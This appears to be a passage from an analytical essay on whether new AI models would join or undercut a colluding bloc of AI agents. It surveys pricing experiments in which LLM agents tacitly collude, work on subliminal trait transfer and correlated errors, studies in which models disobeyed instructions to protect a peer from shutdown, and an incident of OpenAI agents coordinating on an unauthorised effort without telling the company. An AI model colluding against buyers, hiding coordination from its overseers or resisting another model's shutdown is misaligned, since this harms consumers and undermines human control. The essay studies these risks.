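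A delay before release can protect people. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the American framework aims to give defenders early access so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. The Council also warns that finding flaws is often easier than getting them fixed, because many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. According to the law professor Rozenshtein, Amodei also wanted safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

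Open-weight models are hard to use as a defence against an AI bloc because a model good enough to replace the bloc's agents in advanced software work could probably also help criminals break into computers. Keeping the model's weights private and letting only vetted organisations run it would reduce that danger, but the bloc would then need to attack or pressure fewer organisations to block its use.

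A review could also help outsiders if it tested whether a new model would secretly cooperate with other agents. Customers who wanted to escape a bloc would have good reason to pay for a model that had passed. But the reviewers would need tests that the bloc's agents had not designed or run. Developers would also need to know the criteria before spending billions of dollars on training.

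## Does collusion among AI agents survive a different kind of agent?

A new AI model limits a bloc only if it undercuts the bloc's agents instead of matching their terms. There is no bloc to test this on, but several research groups have let language models set prices in simulated markets. The models often charge well above the competitive price, even though nobody tells them to collude and they can't talk to each other. Some experiments then replace one seller with a different kind of agent.

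### How the experiments work

Most of this work follows an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, which Garra (2026) describes in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two copies of the language model GPT-4 sell similar products for 300 rounds. Before setting its price in each round, each copy receives the prices, its own sales and its own profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it wrote for itself in the previous round. Its instructions are to make as much profit as possible in the long run, and it never sees the formula for demand.

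Each unit costs 1, and sales depend on all the prices. If exp(x) means e to the power x, a seller charging pᵢ attracts a share of potential customers equal to

sᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)],

where the sum covers every seller and the 1 stands for people who buy nothing. A seller that raises its price slightly loses some customers but not all of them.

The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. It is 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), or about 1.47 with two sellers. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), or about 1.92, because it would keep the customers who switched from one product to the other.

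Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price under both instructions they tried. Prices were often close to the monopoly level when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability, and lower when they included a reminder that a cheaper product sells more. The researchers also rewound some runs and inserted a note about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose, which suggests such notes help keep prices high.

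### Replacing one of two sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They told "patient" agents to value profit in the next round at 95 per cent of profit now, and short-sighted agents to ignore the future. Each row of the table shows the average of ten runs.

| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
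|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a simpler algorithm that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a simpler algorithm that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Both patient, one large and one small model | 1.78 | 21% |

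Their theoretical model predicted the effects of patience and data. It uses the same loyalty test as the vitamin C example, but adds a chance ρ that the rival notices the cheating. If G is the immediate gain from undercutting and L the loss in each later round, the seller keeps its price high if

δ ≥ G/(G + ρL).

If G is 20 and L is 10, a seller whose rival always notices needs a δ of at least 0.67. If the rival notices only one time in ten, the seller needs a δ of at least 0.95. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent that could see both prices noticed that the other always charged 1.60, and settled on a price of 1.55.

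A short-sighted agent has a δ of zero, so by this reasoning one such agent should end the collusion completely. But prices stayed 10 per cent too high, probably partly because of the umbrella effect. In the reported run, the patient agent charged about 1.65. Under the demand formula, a seller facing that price earns most in a single round by charging about 1.55, which is already above 1.47.

The simpler algorithm was a Q-learner, a program that learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each pair of previous prices. Earlier studies had found that Q-learners can collude with each other. But when the language model was paired with a Q-learner, it held its price at 1.59 for a while, got no steady response, and then cut it. So two kinds of agent that each collude with their own kind may fail to collude with each other.

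Pairing a large model with a small one lowered the price very little, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The large model kept its price fairly steady, and the small one gradually moved towards it. Both came from the same family of models, so their training may also have led to similar behaviour.

### Adding more sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They compared every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so the last column of this table uses the formula above to compare each result with the competitive price for that number.

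| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price, although they may have settled on 2.00 partly because it is a round number. Five agents never settled within 1,000 rounds. Their figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so most of them were charging more than that. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, but by less than the original figures of 11 and 3 per cent suggest.

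### Mixing Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used models from four companies as the four sellers in the same kind of market. Each was its developer's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured profit on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level.

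Results from markets with four copies of the same model varied widely by model. Claude reached 79 per cent, Gemini 72 and DeepSeek 24. GPT came out at −15 per cent because its prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away.

The next table shows the mixed markets. The last column gives the average for the same models when each competed only with copies of itself.

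| Sellers | Average price | Profit in the mixed market | Profit of the same models unmixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 48% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 52% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 29% |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 32% |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 40% |

Mixing did not in itself reduce collusion. The average was 31 per cent across all the mixed markets and 40 per cent across the unmixed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The best supported individual result is the fall in the market with one of each model, which was almost the same in two separate batches of runs. The other results could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

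Still, the models' habits plausibly explain the pattern. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini agents therefore started high and tended to settle high. DeepSeek agents' prices averaged 1.51 when they competed with each other and 1.79 when they competed with Gemini.

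Gemini profited less from this than its partners did. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85, which was 0.06 more than DeepSeek, and reached 59 per cent on the profit scale while DeepSeek reached 87. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini lowered its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. It also earned slightly less than Claude in the market they shared. Gemini, which kept the price high, therefore earned the least of the three collusive models, as the theory of price leadership predicts.

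Including GPT made prices much less likely to settle. They settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT and 102 of the 120 without it. But unstable prices don't necessarily help buyers, who were worse off with four GPT agents than they would have been with a monopolist.

Some of the high prices were also mistakes. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every agent stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and so earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome that none of them had reason to leave.

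### Collusion by dividing the market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, reached a similar conclusion about mixing in a different sort of market. Two firms each decide how much to make of two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply. They can collude by each leaving one product to the other. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

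| Sellers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The difference in costs may have made this easy, since both firms can use it to guess which product each should give up. In a pricing game with identical sellers, the agents have to find a common price without a cost difference to guide them.

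### Which differences matter?

The company that made a model seems to matter less than the instructions and information an agent receives. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this with agents that competed against copies of themselves. Agents that saw the full history of everyone's prices and set a new price every round charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the history with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Making both changes and also letting the agents update their pricing only every 50 rounds left 13 per cent of the original excess.

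So two copies of one model may compete while models from rival companies collude. This helps reconcile the studies. Keppo and colleagues changed what the agents aimed for, what they could see and how they learned, and each change weakened collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used models from different companies but gave both agents the same kind of task and information, and collusion survived. Lee did the same and found that the effect on collusion depended on which models were in the market.

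The other seller's reaction to a high price seems especially important. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every round without one. The language model matched the rule's price, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. By round 21 they had reached the highest price allowed, 0.36, although the rule included nothing about collusion.

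A more sophisticated learning program had the opposite effect. It used its rival's price to calculate what it would have earned at each price it could have charged. It then stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71 per cent of the profit. This persistent undercutting by an outsider led the language model to abandon its high price after about 200 rounds. Both prices fell to about 0.19, which was still above the competitive range.

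Undercutting doesn't always have this effect. When Bichler and colleagues paired two language models that were set up differently and could see each other's prices, one charged 0.36 in every one of the last 100 rounds. The other matched it in two thirds of those rounds and charged one step less in the rest. Because the products were identical, the second model took the whole market whenever it undercut the first, and it earned 66 per cent of the profit. Buyers gained almost nothing, because the average price they paid was still 0.356.

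With three sellers of mixed types, prices ended close to the competitive level, at 0.112 to 0.118. Three identical agents averaged a price of 0.26, and four identical agents held the price at 0.36. These results each come from a single run, so they are weak evidence on how many outsiders it takes to end collusion. Lee's four Claude agents also kept prices high in most runs, so the weaker collusion that Keppo and colleagues found among four sellers may not apply to other models.

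### When another seller enters

Garra comes closer to testing entry. Two DeepSeek agents on their own charged an average of 1.73, above the competitive price of 1.47. Garra then added a third seller that picked its price at random between about 1.43 and 1.52. With that seller in the market, the two agents charged about 1.33, below their new competitive price of 1.39.

The third seller's prices were higher than those the agents ended up charging, so it did not have to undercut anyone. It ignored the agents' prices, which may have helped keep prices down because they could not get it to raise its own. But Garra ran each version only seven times and could not separate this effect from the ordinary pressure of one more competitor. The third seller also set a price in every round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a newcomer arrives after the others have settled on a high price.

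A newcomer that wants to make money may help buyers less than one that prices at random. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a market whose first seller uses a "no-swap-regret" algorithm, meaning one that, in hindsight, could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another. If both sellers use such algorithms, prices end up at the competitive level. But the paper proves that if the first seller uses one and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices end up above that level.

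The first seller also gains. The second seller's strategy can ignore everything the first does, so it contains no threat to punish price cuts. An entrant can therefore keep prices high without joining an agreement, just as the outsiders in earlier sections profited from a cartel's price.

### How far this applies to a bloc

Stronger models may collude more. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, compared with 22 per cent for two patient DeepSeek agents. Making one GPT-5-mini agent short-sighted reduced the markup to 36 per cent, and hiding prices from one agent reduced it to 42 per cent. Both markups were still far above DeepSeek's 22 per cent, though each figure comes from only five runs.

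Telling agents not to collude had mixed results. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues gave them that instruction. In the market with two products, a written ban only lowered the average score from 3.10 to 3.02, while automatic warnings, fines and suspensions lowered it to 1.82. Whoever writes an agent's instructions would also have to include the ban, and a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to do so.

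The simulated sellers could communicate only through their prices or quantities. Members of a bloc might exchange messages and share data, which would remove some of the obstacles that weakened collusion in these experiments. The simulated outsiders could serve every customer they attracted, whereas an AI developer outside a bloc might run out of chips.

All these agents also had profit as their only goal. The short-sighted agent undermined collusion because it gave no weight to future profits. If it had also cared about what the other agents were trying to achieve, it might have kept its price high even when that reduced its own profit.

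## Would newly trained models join a bloc or undercut it?

The agents in those pricing experiments pursued only profit. A newly trained model might have other aims as well, and those could determine whether it limits a bloc.

Suppose buyers want 200 − P units of work at price P, each unit costs 40 to produce, and the bloc sets its output before a newcomer responds. The bloc offers the newcomer a tenth of the joint profit to join.

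| | Newcomer stays out | Newcomer joins |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 80 | 120 |
| Newcomer's profit | 1,600 | 640 |
| Profit of the rest of the bloc | 3,200 | 5,760 |
| Buyers' gain from the market | 7,200 | 3,200 |

A newcomer that wants only its own profit stays out, because it earns £1,600 outside the bloc and £640 inside. If it also values each pound that the rest of the bloc earns at 50p, staying out is worth £1,600 plus half of £3,200, or £3,200. Joining is worth £640 plus half of £5,760, or £3,520, so it joins and gives up £960 of its own profit. It would join at any value above 37.5p. The usual argument that outsiders free-ride on a cartel therefore fails for a newcomer that shares the cartel's aims.

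Caring about the buyers has the opposite effect. The bloc earns 3,200 more in total if the newcomer joins, so it could offer up to 3,200. A selfish newcomer would accept anything above 1,600, so the bloc could buy it off, as cartels have done with other entrants. A newcomer that valued each pound of buyers' gains at more than 40p would refuse even 3,200.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent AI systems from colluding even if they can't trust any single system. Collusion is easier among systems with similar histories and objectives. It is harder when there are more systems, or when they have opposed objectives or adversarial roles, and it is especially fragile if a single defector can spoil it. A bloc that sells its work would be fragile in this way if one outsider had enough chips to serve most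 customers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that this would work on systems much more intelligent than people. He argues that if 20 such systems could all get more by cooperating, they would look for a way to do it, and might find one their designers had not considered. Each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. People would be left out because they can't predict such systems well enough to know which promises to believe.

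Drexler replied that he only had to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, so the two disagree least about the models closest to today's. But Yudkowsky asked what such weak systems could do to protect anyone before stronger ones arrived.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, has suggested a way for AI systems to coordinate easily. Two systems with different aims could jointly build a successor that gives some weight to each aim, and hand their resources to it. The successor would have no reason to break a promise, as either of the original systems might. The two systems would still have to agree on the weights, and that kind of bargaining broke up many cartels.

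This would be difficult for current models, whose aims are spread across billions of parameters rather than written down where another model could read them. Each side would also need to check that the successor matched their agreement. A method good enough for that would probably help people check AI systems too. Similarly, if agents recruited one another by message, a human overseer could pose as an agent and ask about the plan.

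### Could people win over a newcomer?

Different companies own different models, and each would lose money if its agents joined a bloc, so each has a reason to watch its agents closely. A model that lets its owner switch it off or retrain it also makes a poor partner for a bloc, because the owner could stop it from keeping its side of any deal.

AI systems don't need similar aims to cooperate, so a newcomer with unusual aims might join a bloc even if it has no more in common with the other systems than with people. Unless their aims are directly opposed, the newcomer and the bloc may both prefer a share of what they could take from people to the risk of getting nothing.

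Suppose a bloc has an 80 per cent chance of getting its way if a newcomer joins it, and a 60 per cent chance if the newcomer helps people instead. Out of a total of 100 at stake, the bloc promises the newcomer 20 and people promise it 10. If both would keep their promises, joining is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, which is four times the value of helping people, 0.4 × 10, or 4. But if the newcomer trusts people and sees less than a one-in-four chance that the bloc will keep its promise, it does better to help people.

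As AI systems take over more of the work, people will have less to offer allies and may find it harder to compete for them. A newcomer could also accept people's support and abandon them later. A model that already shared some human aims would be a safer ally, since changing sides would set back those aims.

### How one model's traits pass to another

A new model could acquire a bloc's aims during training, perhaps without its developer noticing. Alex Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love a particular animal or tree, had it write only numbers, and trained a second copy on those numbers. The second copy mentioned the first's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the first had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Harmful tendencies also passed through the numbers, even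 after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

The researchers call this subliminal learning. It mostly failed when the two models had different base models, which are the product of the first and largest stage of training. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students with the same base but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both started from the same parameters.

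Cloud and colleagues also proved that a shared starting point makes some influence unavoidable. A simple case shows why. Let Δ be a small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

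Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the outputs are only numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, J is different for each, and the result no longer holds.

In the main experiments, the teacher got its trait from a prompt, without changing its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, explains most of the transfer. Separately trained models needn't represent owls the same way, which may be why the preference rarely passes between them.

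How the student is trained also makes a large difference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When training could change every parameter freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. With a rank-1 adapter, which allows only a narrow range of changes, the figure was 87 per cent. More training examples also strengthened the effect. They found only weak transfer between different base models.

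Small developers that adapt an open-weight model often use a cheap method of this kind. If some of the bloc's agents shared the new model's base model and had written its training data, the new model could pick up their traits. But a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and nobody has shown that a willingness to join other AI systems against people would pass between models in the same way.

### Hidden preferences in ordinary text

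Ordinary-looking text can pass a preference from one model family to another. For *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers at LASR Labs had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer everyday questions in a way that conveyed a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that mentioned the subject, then had an AI judge remove any that might convey the preference. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still developed it, though some developed a preference for a related subject instead. Models trained on the Stalin data, for example, often preferred Lenin.

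The text still contained faint clues. For instance, the answers meant to convey a love of New York recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. One critic argued that this isn't subliminal learning, because there are clues for a good monitor to find. In an informal test, Claude Opus 4.5 read 1,000 examples from each set, with the obvious ones removed, and failed to identify Catholicism or Reagan.

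A different base model is therefore only a partial defence, because a bloc's agents might influence new models from many companies at once if they wrote much of the text that developers use for training.

### Separately built models make similar mistakes

Models may also become alike without learning from one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Their developers train on much of the same public internet, use similar methods to make models helpful, and use the same basic architecture. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which could have affected the result.

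*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined a much larger group, including 349 models in one data set. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes. That would make independent newcomers harder to find, since only a capable model could replace a bloc's agents in difficult work. But accurate models may agree partly because the questions they still get wrong are misleading or have a faulty answer key.

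Adding more models helps little when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine AI models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen on fewer than one item.

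These studies measure models' mistakes rather than their aims. Two models can make the same forecasting error and still respond differently to an invitation to join a bloc. But if shared data and training methods produce similar mistakes, they could also produce similar aims.

### Do models favour one another?

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models follow a crowd more readily when its members are other AI systems. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. The table shows how often the models abandoned their own answer for the crowd's.

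| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that followed |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, in a study that also included humans | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, a different family for all 12 | 6.9% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed AI assistants more often than they followed unlabelled participants. Chance could explain the small difference between humans and unlabelled participants, and the increase for models of the same family. The arbitrary colour groups had effects at least as large as most of the others, so the models may have been reacting to any label that divided "us" from "them". They also resisted answers from GPT models, which counts against a general loyalty among AI systems.

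In another version, one participant gave the correct answer. When that participant came from the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent without the dissenter. An outsider that contradicted a bloc might therefore fail to persuade its members even if it was right. But asking the models to reason step by step halved the effect of an unlabelled crowd and removed most of the differences between groups. Soffer and colleagues also tested only factual questions, where a model loses nothing by changing its answer.

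*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes disobeyed instructions to protect another model from shutdown. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference when the peer was a human employee who might be fired, so the behaviour may not be loyalty to AI in particular.

Agents have also organised themselves outside such tests. In 2026, about 1,200 agents found one another after OpenAI had set them to work separately, and about 700 joined an unauthorised effort without any of them telling the company, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents took over the work. New arrivals can evidently join an existing group, but all these agents came from one developer and had been given the same kind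 of task, so the episode is weak evidence of how a rival company's model would behave.

### Twenty newcomers that may not be independent

Suppose each of 20 newcomers independently joins the bloc with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that all of them join is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one stays out.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all the newcomers have a trait that makes them join. If they don't have it, each joins with a probability of 80 per cent. Any one newcomer still joins 90 per cent of the time, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. But the chance of at least one outsider among n newcomers is now

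0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Newcomers | Chance of an outsider if choices are independent | Chance if they may share the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Adding newcomers can't raise the last column above 50 per cent, because it makes no difference when all of them have the trait. A regulator that tested newcomers one at a time could easily miss this, because each newcomer has the same 90 per cent chance of joining in both cases.

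If people need several outsiders, a shared trait among newcomers can improve the chance of getting them, because outsiders then tend to appear together or not at all. The probability of at least five outsiders among the 20 newcomers is about 4 per cent if they choose independently and 19 per cent if they may share the trait. Because software can be copied, though, one willing model may be enough if its owner has the chips to run many copies.

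### What would make newcomers more independent?

In the same example, people could draw the 20 newcomers from several lineages, each with its own base model and training data. Suppose each lineage independently has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the trait.

| Lineages | Newcomers in each | Chance of at least one outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 49% |
| 2 | 10 | 69% |
| 4 | 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 2 | 86% |
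| 20 | 1 | 88% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few lineages. On these numbers, a second independent lineage would help people far more than any number of additional models in the first.

Lineages from separate developers aren't necessarily independent. Two companies may adapt the same open-weight model, or train their own base models on the same websites or, as the developers of Apertus did, on other models' answers. Avoiding other models' answers would make a newcomer more independent but might make it less capable. Developers could at least record which models wrote or graded their training data, so that customers could tell which newcomers had a common source.

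Newcomers can also have different goals. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes research proposing a mixture of AI systems with different values that would keep one another in check. The researchers gave models different priorities, such as human welfare or the environment, and tried to push them towards extreme positions. GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but also harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and produced a wider range of views.

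The researchers consider this openness to influence an advantage because other systems can correct a model that goes wrong. But a bloc could also use it to persuade a newcomer that started out independent. Priorities that come only from a prompt may be especially easy to change, since anyone who controls the prompt can replace them.
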